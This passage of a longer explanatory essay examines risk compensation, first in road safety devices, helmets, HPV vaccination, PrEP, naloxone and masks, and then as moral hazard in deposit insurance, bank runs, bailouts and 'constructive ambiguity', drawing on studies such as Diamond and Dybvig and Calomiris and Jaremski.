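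Police reports avoid the problem of long trends by letting researchers compare people within the same set of crashes. Maheshri and Winston object that these reports leave out everyone who didn't crash. Suppose a group of drivers has 200 crashes a year, of which 10% are fatal, and 20 people die. They start wearing belts and drive faster. Now they have 300 crashes, of which 5% are fatal, and 15 people die. The crash reports show that belts halved the risk of dying in a crash, which would have prevented 10 deaths if the number of crashes had stayed the same. Only 5 were prevented, so the offset is 50%. Crash tests have the same weakness because they don't measure changes in how people drive.

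Maheshri and Winston therefore prefer totals for whole states, which include the drivers who never crashed. As support, they point out that most estimates from crash tests and police reports suggest belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of state laws find around 10% or less. They attribute the gap to biases in the first two methods, including a failure to account for drivers' behaviour.

Much of the gap arises simply because the larger figures measure a belt's effect on someone who wears it, while the smaller ones measure a law's effect on a whole state, where many people already wore belts and many others ignored the law. Before the laws, average use was about 31%. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45%, and a primary law raises use to 53%, deaths in cars should fall by about 12%, provided the new wearers are typical drivers. A secondary law should reduce them by about 6%. Cohen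 and Einav found reductions of 5.9% and 4.0%, so about half of the expected reduction would have been offset under primary laws and about a third under secondary ones.

Even these offsets may not come from faster driving. Belt laws may persuade careful drivers who seldom crash, while the most dangerous drivers still go without a belt. If so, increases in belt use should save more lives once the last hold-outs begin to comply. Cohen and Einav looked for this pattern and found no sign of it, but state averages are a coarse way to test for it.

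State totals can put limits on estimates of a safety measure's net effect, including its effect on pedestrians, but they don't show how anyone drove. Maheshri and Winston hope that sensors in cars and on roads will continuously record how people drive in cars with and without a given device. They concede that drivers would still choose which cars to buy.

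## Experiments with protective equipment and preventive medicine

Even when researchers assign a safety device at random, the people who receive it usually know they have it. If they fare no better than the control group, the device may not work, or they may have relied on it too much.

Medical researchers can separate a drug's effect from any change in behaviour by blinding. Everyone takes identical pills, and nobody knows which ones contain the drug. Both groups then have the same reasons to be careful or careless, so a difference in infections measures the drug's effect alone. In an open-label trial, people know what they are taking, and the result combines the drug's effect with any change in behaviour. If a drug prevents 80% of infections in a blinded trial and 60% in an open-label one, among similar people who take it equally reliably, then behaviour has offset a quarter of the benefit.

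### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer and, on most surfaces, stops sooner. *Improved safety through improved technical measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) describes a trial that randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. The trial tested Gerald Wilde's prediction that the brakes wouldn't reduce accidents, because they don't change how much risk drivers accept.

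The accident records for 1981 to 1983 were consistent with Wilde's theory. Pfafferott reports in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design* that the drivers with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others over the same mileage. Engineers had expected the brakes to prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes. But the taxis had 747 accidents in all, and even if these were split evenly between the groups, chance alone could have shifted the comparison by about 14% either way, so the trial is poor evidence that the drivers offset exactly 100% of the brakes' safety benefit.

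The study is better evidence that drivers changed how they drove. In 1985 and 1986 the researchers measured acceleration and recorded behaviour and attitudes. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating the brakes in some conditions. A driver who overestimates his brakes has made a mistake, like the pedestrians who trusted painted crossings, rather than chosen to trade safety for speed.

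*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001), a report for the American road safety agency, describes a Canadian experiment by Smiley and Rochford in which 80 people drove on a closed course, half of them with antilock brakes. All the drivers with antilock brakes heard an explanation of the benefits, but only 20 of them also practised emergency stops. Those 20 drove faster than the people with ordinary brakes. The 20 who had only heard the explanation did not drive significantly faster.

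Mazzae and colleagues then looked for the same effect on real roads. They measured the speed of passing cars from bridges over four Ohio highways and filmed the number plates to find out which cars had antilock brakes. Cars with antilock brakes went slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant. The agency concluded that drivers were not adapting to the brakes in ordinary driving. That goes further than the evidence, because the team watched only fast, divided roads in daylight, where drivers seldom need to brake hard. The response may also have been weak because some drivers didn't know they had antilock brakes. In a telephone survey from the same programme, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had them.

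Taxi drivers know whether their cars have airbags or antilock brakes. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) covered 213 taxis in Oslo. Drivers with antilock brakes followed the car in front more closely, but the study found no clear response to airbags. This fits Leonard Evans's view that drivers respond to what they can feel, although the equipment was not randomly assigned.

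Knowing more about a device may also help people use it. In a British survey by TRL, a transport research laboratory, drivers of cars with antilock brakes had fewer accidents if they understood the brakes better. Well-informed drivers may be more careful anyway, but the finding fits poorly with the view that drivers are safest when they don't know about their protection.

### Bicycle helmets

In the eye-tracker experiment by Gamble and Walker, 39 people wore the helmet and 41 the cap. They played a computer game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon and added pretend money. A player could bank the money at any time, but lost it if the balloon burst, which could happen on any press from the first to the 128th. On balloons that didn't burst, people in helmets pressed an average of 40 times and people in caps 31 times.

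That is a fairly large difference for a psychology experiment, but the extra risk wasn't reckless. Stopping at about 64 presses would have earned the most money on average, and both groups stopped far short of that. By a rough calculation that assumes every player always stopped at their group's average, the helmet group's extra presses raised its expected winnings by about 18%.

Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmets unconsciously reminded people of safety. Schmidt and colleagues later recorded brain activity while people played a different gambling game, and reported weaker signs of cognitive control in those wearing helmets. Their experiment tested a possible mechanism but did not repeat the balloon game. One result from 80 people is weak evidence for such a surprising effect, especially since other laboratories have failed to reproduce many similar findings about unconscious cues.

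Experiments on actual bicycles had different results. As Gamble and Walker recount, Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg had people ride down a steep hill with and without a helmet. Regular helmet users rode more slowly without one, but people who didn't normally wear a helmet rode no faster with one. The regular users may have come to rely on their helmets over the years, or may have felt uneasy without familiar equipment.

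The Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute's *Study blames bicycle helmets for risk compensation* (2016, since updated) quotes a 2019 review in which eighteen studies found no support for the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks, and three had mixed results. Many of these studies compared people who chose to wear a helmet with people who didn't, so the caution of typical helmet wearers could have hidden some compensation. The 2023 review *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* found it unclear whether behavioural effects raise or lower injuries, but concluded that the fall in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs them. Meta-analyses of crash data find that helmets reduce head injuries by around half. Cyclists would have to crash about twice as often to cancel that benefit, and no study of helmets has found a change nearly that large.

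### Vaccination against HPV

Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and causes most cervical cancer. When health services began offering girls a vaccine, some parents feared that it would encourage the girls to have sex earlier or with less care.

Ontario started vaccinating grade 8 girls against human papillomavirus (HPV) in 2007, so girls born in 1994 could get the vaccine at school and girls born in 1993 could not. *Effect of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination on clinical indicators of sexual behaviour among adolescent girls* (Smith et al., 2015) used this cut-off as a natural experiment with about 260,000 girls. It measured pregnancies and non-HPV sexually transmitted infections recorded by doctors, so the results didn't depend on what teenagers were willing to admit. It estimated that vaccination lowered these by 4%, with a margin of error from a 19% fall to a 14% rise.

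Even a 14% rise would be small compared with the protection the vaccine gives. In Sweden, Lei and colleagues (2020) found 88% less cervical cancer among women vaccinated before the age of 17 than among unvaccinated women. The possible rise would still matter to the girls affected, since the vaccine does not prevent pregnancy. But the vaccine's narrow protection may also explain why vaccinated girls hardly changed their behaviour. They still have nearly all their reasons for caution, and the vaccine protects them only from a cancer that might have appeared decades later.

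### Pills that prevent HIV

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), which prevents HIV infection, gives people more reason to change their behaviour, because avoiding HIV is one of the main reasons men who have sex with men use condoms.

In the blinded iPrEx trial, which Grant and colleagues reported in 2010, 2,499 men and transgender women in six countries received PrEP or a placebo. PrEP reduced infections by 44%, though many participants didn't take the pills regularly. Reported condom use rose in both groups, probably helped by regular counselling. Marcus and colleagues (2013) used the same trial to study belief separately from protection. They found no sign that participants who thought they were getting the drug took more risks than the other participants. But staff had told everyone that the drug was unproven and that their pills might be placebos, so few had good reason to rely on them.

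The PROUD trial in England was open-label, so the 544 men in it knew whether they were getting PrEP, medication that prevents HIV. Half received it immediately and half had to wait a year. McCormack and colleagues (2016) reported 3 HIV infections in the first group and 20 in the second, a reduction of 86%. There was some sign that men took more risks when on PrEP, as 21% of them reported receptive anal sex without condoms with ten or more partners, compared with 12% of those waiting. Other sexually transmitted infections were about as common in both groups.

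Comparing PROUD with iPrEx can't show how much riskier behaviour offset the protection from PrEP, because the trials differed too much in their participants and in how reliably they took the pills. The French and Canadian IPERGAY trial is more useful because it had a blinded phase followed by an open one. In the blinded phase, PrEP also reduced infections by 86%. Once all the participants knew they had the real drug, the share who had not used a condom the last time they had receptive anal sex rose from 77% to 86% (Molina et al., 2017). Only one person caught HIV in the open phase. Even if knowing they were protected made these men less careful, it didn't visibly reduce their protection against HIV.

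The change in behaviour looks larger outside trials. Holt and colleagues (2018) surveyed gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney while PrEP use rose from 2% to 24%. Among men with casual partners, consistent condom use fell from 46% to 31%. Traeger and colleagues (2018) combined open-label studies and found more rectal chlamydia among men on PrEP, although regular check-ups would have found some infections that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

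A man who stops using condoms while taking PrEP isn't necessarily reckless, because he gains something he values at little risk of HIV to himself or his partners. But he may pass on other infections, most of which doctors can cure.

### Naloxone

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if someone gives it in time. American states passed laws making it easier to obtain at different times, which the economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee used as a natural experiment. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), they found that the laws led to more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, with no overall fall in deaths and a 14% rise in the Midwest. They suggested that some people used more opioids, or stronger ones, because an overdose had become less likely to kill them.

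Frank, Humphreys and Pollack replied in *Health Affairs* that a law is a poor measure of how much naloxone people have. If few extra doses reached drug users, deaths would have stayed the same even if users behaved no differently. Fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, was also spreading through different regions at different times, which could explain the result in the Midwest. The extra emergency visits are ambiguous too, because people revived with naloxone often go to hospital, and survivors can overdose again.

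Other economists used similar methods and got different results. Rees and colleagues estimated that the laws reduced opioid deaths by roughly a tenth. Abouk, Pacula and Powell (2019) found a reduction of around a quarter or more where the law let pharmacists supply naloxone on their own authority, and no clear benefit from weaker laws. That difference supports the objection that many of the laws delivered little naloxone. Tse and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies of drug users themselves and found no evidence that having naloxone led them to use more drugs.

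The compensation Doleac and Mukherjee described would have to be very large. If naloxone halved the chance that an overdose was fatal, overdoses would have to double to leave deaths unchanged. Drug users also have reasons not to count on naloxone, since somebody else has to be there to give it and it can bring on immediate withdrawal. Moral hazard among some users remains possible, but the state laws are weak evidence for it.

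### Masks in Bangladesh

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some health officials worried that people in masks would stop keeping their distance. Abaluck and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, randomly assigned 600 Bangladeshi villages to a mask campaign or no campaign. Observers in public places recorded whether people wore masks and stayed at least an arm's length apart. The campaign raised mask use from 13% to 42%, and distancing also rose, from 24% to 29%.

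In Evans's terms this was positive feedback, because people's behaviour added to the protection. But besides handing out masks, the campaign had local leaders endorse them and promoters remind people in the street to wear them, which may have made the disease seem more serious. A trial without the reminders might have turned out differently. In online experiments by Luckman and colleagues (2021), people looking at pictures of public places said they would stay closer to others if masks were worn.

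Symptomatic infections fell by about 9% in the villages with the mask campaign. Chikina, Pegden and Recht questioned that estimate because staff knew which villages had the campaign and enrolled more people there. The observations of distancing don't depend on who enrolled, but the observers could see the masks, so they weren't blinded either.

### When people give up a precaution

Whether people can feel the protection working helps explain the difference between brakes and airbags, but it doesn't explain PrEP, which nobody can feel. People may also drop a precaution because it is burdensome and the protection makes it seem less necessary. PrEP can replace condoms, which many men dislike and must use every time they have sex. Antilock brakes give a taxi driver less reason to keep a long gap, which slows him down and reduces his earnings. The HPV vaccine makes no everyday precaution unnecessary,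 and naloxone leaves a drug user with good reasons to avoid an overdose. This explanation fits Hedlund's conditions, but it was proposed after the results were known, and nobody has tested it by varying only how burdensome the precaution is.

The strength of the protection matters as much as the change in behaviour. If a drug prevents 95% of infections and people respond by doubling their exposure, they still have 90% fewer infections than before, so the extra exposure offsets only about 5% of the drug's benefit. If a device removes 20% of the risk, the same response would leave them with 60% more harm than without it.

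## Bank records: deposit insurance prevents panic and invites risk

Deposit insurance is a promise to repay a bank's customers if the bank can't. Much of its benefit depends on people knowing about it, whereas antilock brakes work whether or not the driver knows the car has them. Customers who trust the promise have no reason to rush to withdraw their money, and such a rush can destroy a bank. But the bank's owners also know about the promise, and it lets them take risks with money that the customers have stopped watching.

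### A bank with 100 depositors

Banks let customers withdraw deposits at any time but lend the money out for years. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents a mathematical model of why people want this arrangement and why it is fragile. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains the model using numerical examples.

Suppose that 100 people have $1 each. They can invest in a project that returns $2 per dollar after two years, but only the original dollar if they stop it after one. After one year, 25 of them will need their money, but nobody knows in advance which ones. A person who invests alone ends up with either $1 or $2. A bank can pool the money and offer everyone a choice of $1.28 after one year or $1.81 after two. This pays slightly less on average ($1.68 against $1.75), but cautious people prefer it because they would get $1.28 instead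 of $1 if they needed their money early.

If only those 25 people withdraw early, the bank stops $32 worth of projects to pay them. The other $68 grows to $136, which gives the remaining 75 depositors $1.81 each. That is more than they would get by withdrawing early, so they wait.

But suppose that a depositor who could wait expects 57 people to withdraw after one year. The bank would have to stop about $73 worth of projects to pay them, and the remaining $27 would grow to $54. The other 43 people would get $1.26 each, so she would rather take $1.28 now. Others with the same expectation will do the same. Soon all 100 are trying to withdraw, and the bank runs out of money after paying 78 of them. The projects were sound, but the run has reduced the total payout from $168 to $100.

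Anything that nearly all depositors notice can start a run. Diamond's example is a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance, which can cause a run even if many readers know it is wrong, because they expect others to act on it. He also thinks banks are sensible to have large lobbies, so that queues don't reach the street.

The bank could stop the run by refusing to pay anyone after the first 25. In practice it doesn't know how many people will need their money, so a freeze might deny money to some who need it. A government guarantee to make up any shortfall avoids this problem. A depositor who can wait knows she will get $1.81 whatever the others do, so she waits. Only 25 people withdraw, and the government pays nothing. Diamond and Dybvig point out that the government has an advantage over a private insurer because it can back its promise with the power to tax instead of holding reserves.

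A secret guarantee would not have stopped this run. All 100 depositors would still have rushed to the bank. Their withdrawals would have stopped every project, and the guarantor would have had to find another $28 to pay each depositor $1.28. The case for hiding a guardian is therefore weak when the danger comes from people's fear of what others will do.

Partial guarantees may not calm people. In September 2007 customers queued outside the British bank Northern Rock, although a national scheme covered their first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. The queues disappeared after the government promised to protect all existing deposits at the bank.

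### A gamble with insured money

The projects in Diamond and Dybvig's model carry no risk if they run to completion. Diamond and Dybvig acknowledged that moral hazard would arise if a manager could choose riskier investments without outsiders noticing. They thought some form of government insurance would probably still be desirable, but that regulation would have to accompany it.

Suppose a bank owes insured depositors 90 and can hold either of two assets. One will be worth 102 for certain. The other is equally likely to be worth 130 or 60.

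| Asset | Average value | Owners expect to gain | Insurer expects to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 for certain | 102 | 12 | 0 |
| 130 or 60 | 95 | 20 | 15 |

If the gamble succeeds, the owners repay the depositors and keep 40. If it fails, they get nothing and the insurer pays the missing 30. The gamble is reckless because it is worth 7 less on average than the safe asset, but the owners still prefer it because they expect to gain 8 by switching, while the insurer expects to lose 15.

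Uninsured depositors could prevent this if they could see what the bank was holding. They would get only 60 if the gamble failed, so they would want 120 if it succeeded, to bring their average back to 90. The owners would then have an even chance of keeping 10, an average of 5, so they would choose the safe asset. Economists call this pressure from depositors market discipline. Insured depositors get 90 in either case, so they have no reason to apply it.

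### Insured banks in the American farm states

Between 1907 and 1917, eight American states passed laws to insure deposits at state-chartered banks. Federally chartered banks, called national banks, often operated in the same places but could not join. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Stealing Deposits*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They compared insured banks with uninsured ones in the same states and in neighbouring states, using the accounts of 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks between 1900 and 1920. The accounts of individual insured banks came from Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota.

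Insurance raised the insured banks' deposits by about 31% and their loans by about 25%, relative to the comparison banks. Cash fell by 3.5 percentage points as a share of their assets, and capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first, fell by 2.6 points. Depositors had previously moved their money away from state banks with little capital or a high share of loans, but they hardly reacted to these warning signs once a bank was insured.

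Nebraska and South Dakota both passed deposit insurance laws in 1909, but these had no effect until further laws brought the insurance into operation, in 1911 and 1916. Deposits at their state banks made no unusual jump until then, which is evidence against the possibility that states adopted insurance when their banks were about to expand anyway.

How much more risk the insured banks took depended on their opportunities. Crop prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919, when the First World War reduced the world's supply, and most of the growth in insured banks' deposits and loans came in counties whose crops had risen in value. Before the war, insurance had lowered the share of cash by only 0.4 points, although capital had already fallen by 2.2 points. James Hedlund's conditions for drivers seem to apply here too, since the bankers had a motive to take more risk as soon as they were insured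 but lacked the opportunity until the boom.

Crop prices collapsed after 1920. The insurance funds were small and had no state guarantee, and all of them stopped operating during the 1920s. Depositors lost money in every insured state except Texas. Like the pedestrians who trusted painted crossings, they had relied on protection that was too weak. A fund with enough money would have protected them, but bankers would still have had the same reasons to gamble. The federal insurance that Congress created in 1933 also has a fund much smaller than its promises, but federal taxpayers stand behind it. In 2016, the fund held $75 billion against about $7 trillion of insured deposits, according to a later brief by Calomiris and Jaremski.

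Not everyone finds such a strong effect in the early state schemes. Felipe Aldunate compared three pairs of states one year before and one year after insurance began, and found that deposits grew faster but risk-taking and failures did not increase. Calomiris and Jaremski suspect that his result reflects his small sample. They also report that Chung and Richardson found no link between insurance and the number of banks that suspended business in the 1920s, though mismanagement caused unusually many suspensions in the insured states before the collapse.

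Selection also contributed to the failures, because Kansas let banks choose whether to join and the stronger ones tended to stay out. By 1920 capital made up about 17% of assets at uninsured state banks and 13% at insured ones. Other researchers found that insured banks in Kansas failed much more often than uninsured ones, but some of that difference may come from which banks joined. The main study's estimates are less affected by this problem because it followed the same banks before and after insurance.

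### Calm years and crisis years

The number of countries with an explicit deposit insurance scheme rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after Diamond and Dybvig's article, according to the Cato Institute. *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2002) examined 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely. The association was stronger where coverage was more generous, where governments had freed banks to set their own interest rates, and where legal and other institutions were weak. But a government may introduce insurance because its banks are already becoming riskier, in which case comparisons between countries would overstate how much risk the insurance causes.

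*How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2012) reduced this problem by using each country's 2003 deposit insurance and following 4,109 publicly traded banks in 96 countries from 2004 to 2009. One of its measures of safety was the z-score, which compares a bank's profits and capital with how much its profits usually vary. A bank with a higher score could survive a larger unexpected loss.

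In the calm years from 2004 to 2006, z-scores were about 38% lower in countries with deposit insurance, after adjusting for differences between banks and between economies. During the financial crisis, from 2007 to 2009, z-scores were about 25% higher in those countries. In countries that covered deposits in full, they were 51% lower in the calm years and 28% higher in the crisis, but only about 2% of the observations came from countries with full coverage.

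We would expect this pattern if insurance encourages gambling in good times and prevents panic in bad ones. But some of the apparent benefit of insurance during the crisis may only reflect how badly American banks did. The study counted a country as insured only if it had an explicit scheme and had fully compensated depositors the last time a bank failed. Its summary figures suggest that about half of the observations came from the United States, where the crisis began, and that the United States counted as uninsured under this definition.

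Anginer and colleagues conclude that insurance did more harm than good over the six years, because the difference in the calm years was larger. But a bank needs its safety margin most in a crisis, so the larger difference did not necessarily matter more. The averages are also little help in estimating the damage the prevented runs would have done.

### The savings and loan crisis

Owners have the strongest reason to gamble when their bank is already insolvent. Suppose the safe asset in the earlier example is worth only 88, while the bank still owes 90. The owners would get nothing from the safe asset but would expect 20 from the gamble. Uninsured depositors would probably withdraw their money from such a bank, while insured depositors have little reason to.

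American savings and loan associations had made long mortgage loans at fixed interest rates, and in the early 1980s they had to pay much higher rates to keep their depositors. By 1982 the industry had almost no capital left. Congress had raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 in 1980, and the government then loosened capital standards and let the associations make riskier loans. Regulators allowed many insolvent associations to stay open, hoping they would recover. Some grew quickly by offering high interest on insured deposits and put the money into commercial property.

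Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, writing for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 2000, counted 1,043 savings and loan failures between 1986 and 1995. They estimated the total cost at $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion. Higher interest rates caused the first losses, and fraud and falling property prices added to the later ones, so moral hazard doesn't account for the whole cost. But insurance let insolvent institutions keep raising money long after uninsured depositors would have withdrawn theirs, and regulators left these institutions open when they could have closed them.

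### Premiums, capital rules and supervision

An insurer can discourage the gamble by charging a higher premium for it. If the bank in the example pays a premium of 2 whichever asset it holds, its owners expect 10 from the safe asset and 18 from the gamble, so they still gamble. If the premium is 15 for the gamble and nothing for the safe asset, they expect 5 from the gamble and 12 from the safe asset, so they choose the safe asset. This works only if the insurer can tell which asset the bank holds.

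Capital rules can work even when the insurer can't see the asset. Suppose the owners must supply another 20 of their own money, so that the bank owes depositors 70 instead of 90. The safe asset now leaves them 32. The gamble leaves them 60 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of 30. They prefer the safe asset because more of the loss would be theirs, and they would do so at any debt below 74. A more tempting gamble would require more capital, and a bank that loses money may no longer have enough capital to keep its owners careful.

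Supervisors can therefore help by checking banks' capital and acting before it runs out. After the savings and loan crisis, a 1991 law required American regulators to charge riskier banks higher premiums. It also required them to restrict banks whose capital fell too low, and in general to close those that had almost none left. Closing a bank while its assets still cover its deposits protects the insurer and keeps the bank's owners from taking a last gamble.

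Anginer and colleagues found some evidence that the effect of deposit insurance depends on supervision. They studied the extent to which one bank's troubles endangered a country's whole banking system. Where supervisors had strong legal powers, full deposit coverage had no detectable ill effect in the calm years and was associated with less danger in the crisis. Where supervisors had weaker powers, it was associated with more danger in both periods. The study measured powers such as the right to replace a bank's managers, not how well supervisors used them, and it included few banks with full coverage.

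### Silicon Valley Bank and the limit on coverage

American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, for each type of account ownership. In theory, only depositors above the limit then have a reason to watch the bank. At Silicon Valley Bank in California, more than 90% of deposits were above the limit. Many belonged to technology companies and their investors.

The bank had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all its deposits, and asked for another $100 billion on 10 March, the day regulators closed the bank.

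As in the model's run, customers knew one another, heard the same news and could see others leaving. But the bank's losses were real, so a guarantee would not have solved its underlying problem. The limit on coverage also failed in both its purposes, since depositors with millions at stake did little to restrain the bank while it was taking the risk and then all left at once. Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that they had not acted forcefully enough.

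On 12 March the government promised to protect all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, and at Signature Bank in New York, which had just failed too. It did not protect shareholders, and the senior managers lost their jobs. The owners therefore gained nothing from the promise, unlike the owners in the gambling example, who keep the profits when they win. The promise came too late to have caused the bank's choices, unless its customers had expected it. It may affect what large depositors elsewhere expect. (The next section discusses rescues of whole banks and uncertainty about who will be rescued.)

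The decision revived the argument over how much to insure. Philip Dybvig had already said in an interview with the Olin Blog (2017) that complete deposit insurance is better than limited insurance. In May 2023 the FDIC compared a somewhat higher limit, unlimited coverage, and much higher coverage for the accounts businesses use to make payments, and considered the last most promising. In 2025 Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Angela Alsobrooks, a Democrat, proposed insuring up to $10 million in transaction accounts that pay no interest, except at the largest banks.

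Supporters of a higher deposit insurance limit argue that a firm with $2 million in the bank to pay its staff can't be expected to audit the bank, and that such firms move their money to the largest banks in a scare because they expect the government to protect those banks whatever the official limit is. Opponents reply that more than 99% of accounts are already below the limit, that all banks may have to pay higher premiums, and that large depositors would stop caring how their bank behaves.

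The more closely these depositors watch their banks now, the more discipline a higher insurance limit would remove. Silicon Valley Bank's customers reacted only when it was nearly too late. A century earlier, depositors in the farm states moved their money away from weak banks until insurance gave them less reason to do so.

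## Bailouts, alliances and deliberately uncertain promises

Deposit insurance is a written promise with a published limit. A bailout, in which a government or some other body saves a failing bank with new money, usually isn't promised in advance, so bankers have to guess whether they would get one. If bailouts make bankers careless, they do so through this guess, which researchers can't observe. Comparing rescued banks with other banks doesn't help much, because rescuers only save banks already in trouble.

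### Banks that expect a rescue

Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, used records of 3,517 German banks from 1995 to 2006. In an average year, about 8% were in distress, meaning they would have failed without help. The banking associations' rescue funds gave new capital to about three-quarters of these banks, and the rest had to merge with healthier ones.

The study first estimated each bank's chance of a rescue if it got into trouble, partly from local politics. Rescues were rarer around state elections, and more common in states where the funds had recently saved a large share of distressed banks. Neither factor should directly change how a bank lends, so if banks with better prospects of rescue get into trouble more often, the likely reason is that they expect help.

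The chance of rescue was 38% for a bank with fairly low bailout prospects and 89% for one with high prospects. In the published version, *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012), a difference of this kind raised a bank's yearly chance of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%.

A rough estimate from these figures is that about 4 in 100 banks with low prospects of rescue would get into trouble each year and not be rescued. With high prospects, the number would fall to 0.7 if the banks behaved as before, and to 1.0 if they took the extra risk. The extra risk therefore offsets only about 9% of the reduction, but the funds would have to rescue about 8 banks a year instead of 6. Most of the cost of the banks' behaviour falls on whoever pays for the rescues.

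The result depends on the assumption that a state's past rescues affect banks only through the banks' expectations. Regional trouble that lasts for years could cause both the earlier rescues and the later distress. Dam and Koetter adjusted for local bankruptcies, growth and unemployment, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

In the same study, warnings from supervisors had no detectable effect on moral hazard. Fines reduced it, as did actions aimed at a bank's managers, such as limiting their responsibilities. Only the effect of fines held up under other measures of risk.

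### Banks that lose a guarantee

Governments usually introduce guarantees during a crisis, when much else is changing too. A court case in Germany allowed researchers to study what happens when guarantees are removed. Public guarantees had long protected German savings banks, and commercial banks complained that this was unfair competition. In July 2001 the European Union ordered Germany to phase the guarantees out by 2005.

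Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, matched 452 German savings banks with the accounts of about 88,000 business customers. After the decision to remove the banks' guarantees, the average borrower's financial health score rose by 7.7% because the banks dropped their riskiest customers. The score rose despite a recession in 2002, which should have lowered it. The average loan shrank by 17.5%, and interest rates rose by 0.88 percentage points even though the remaining borrowers were safer. Other German banks, which had never had the guarantee, showed no such changes.

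The banks with the riskiest customers before 2001 changed the most, as we would expect if they had been relying most on the guarantee. But this may partly be chance, since banks with unusually bad figures in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next. The study also can't show how much of the lending they gave up was reckless. Savings banks have a legal duty to give local firms access to credit, and some of the firms they dropped may have been worth the risk.

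The same decision had the opposite effect on the Landesbanken, large regional banks that the savings banks partly own. Hainz and her colleagues compared their lending with that of private banks. Losing the guarantee damaged the Landesbanken's credit ratings and raised their borrowing costs, and they lent to riskier borrowers after 2001. The effect was strongest in the banks that stood to lose the most value.

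Economists can explain this too. A guarantee lets a bank borrow cheaply, which makes the bank more valuable, so its owners have more to lose and are more careful. Removing the guarantee gives them less to lose. The Landesbanken could also keep issuing guaranteed bonds until 2005, so they had four years of cheap borrowing left. Protection therefore both encourages and discourages risk-taking, and the balance can differ even between neighbouring banks under the same law.

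### Approval without the money

In October 2008 the American government offered to invest in banks that applied for help. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, used company reports to trace what happened to 521 listed banks. Of these, 416 applied, regulators approved 329, and 51 of the approved banks never took the money.

Compared with rejected banks, approved banks did not lend significantly more. But they became 4.9 percentage points more likely to grant mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income, and they moved from government bonds into riskier securities. Their ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6%, so they looked safer by the usual regulatory measure. That measure hardly distinguishes a risky mortgage from a safe one, and a broader estimate of their default risk rose by 21.4%.

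The 51 banks that were approved for the money but never took it increased their risk about as much as the banks that did, so neither the new capital nor the rules that came with it can explain their increase. Duchin and Sosyura think banks saw approval as a sign that the government would probably save them in the future.

That reading has weaknesses. Fifty-one is a small group, and banks that turn down public money may differ from those that accept it. Rejected banks may have become more cautious after learning that they were on their own, which would widen the gap even if no approved bank became bolder. Regulators may also have approved the banks best able to take risks. To reduce this last problem, the study used the fact that banks were more likely to be approved if their local member of Congress sat on a committee that shaped the programme.

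The study left out seventeen of the largest banks. Esade's *Risky business* describes later work by Del Viva and colleagues, who covered 1980 to 2014 and also concluded that bailouts encourage the rescued banks to take risks.

### How a belief in rescue grows

Suppose a bank can make a bet that gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 100 otherwise. Without a rescuer, the bet loses 12 on average. If the bank believes that someone will cover the loss with probability r, it expects to gain:

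0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 × (1 − r) = 20r − 12

The bet is therefore profitable for the bank on average only if r is above 60%. If the rescuer has to supply the 100, the bet is reckless at any value of r, because the bank and the rescuer together still lose 12 on average.

The bank has to estimate r from what it has seen. Suppose it knows of three failing banks, one of which the government rescued, and estimates r by counting cases. It then watches what happens to the next four.

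| What the bank has seen | Believed chance of rescue | Expected gain from the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rescue in 3 failures | 33% | −5.3 |
| Another rescue | 50% | −2.0 |
| Another rescue | 60% | 0 |
| Another rescue | 67% | +1.3 |
| A refusal | 57% | −0.6 |

Each rescue makes the next bet more attractive. In this example, one refusal is enough to stop the betting, but a refusal has less effect after a longer record of rescues. If the government had rescued ten more banks in a row, the perceived chance of another rescue would be 85%, and it would take six consecutive refusals to bring it back below 60%.

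### Constructive ambiguity

A rescuer who can't credibly refuse, like Buchanan's Samaritan, might still avoid promising anything. Gerald Corrigan, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, recommended this to a Senate committee in May 1990. According to Wrightson's *E. Gerald Corrigan*, a collection of his statements, he wanted the authorities to leave it uncertain what they would do about a troubled bank, how and when, which he called "constructive ambiguity". He knew that people in financial markets dislike uncertainty and said that was the point.

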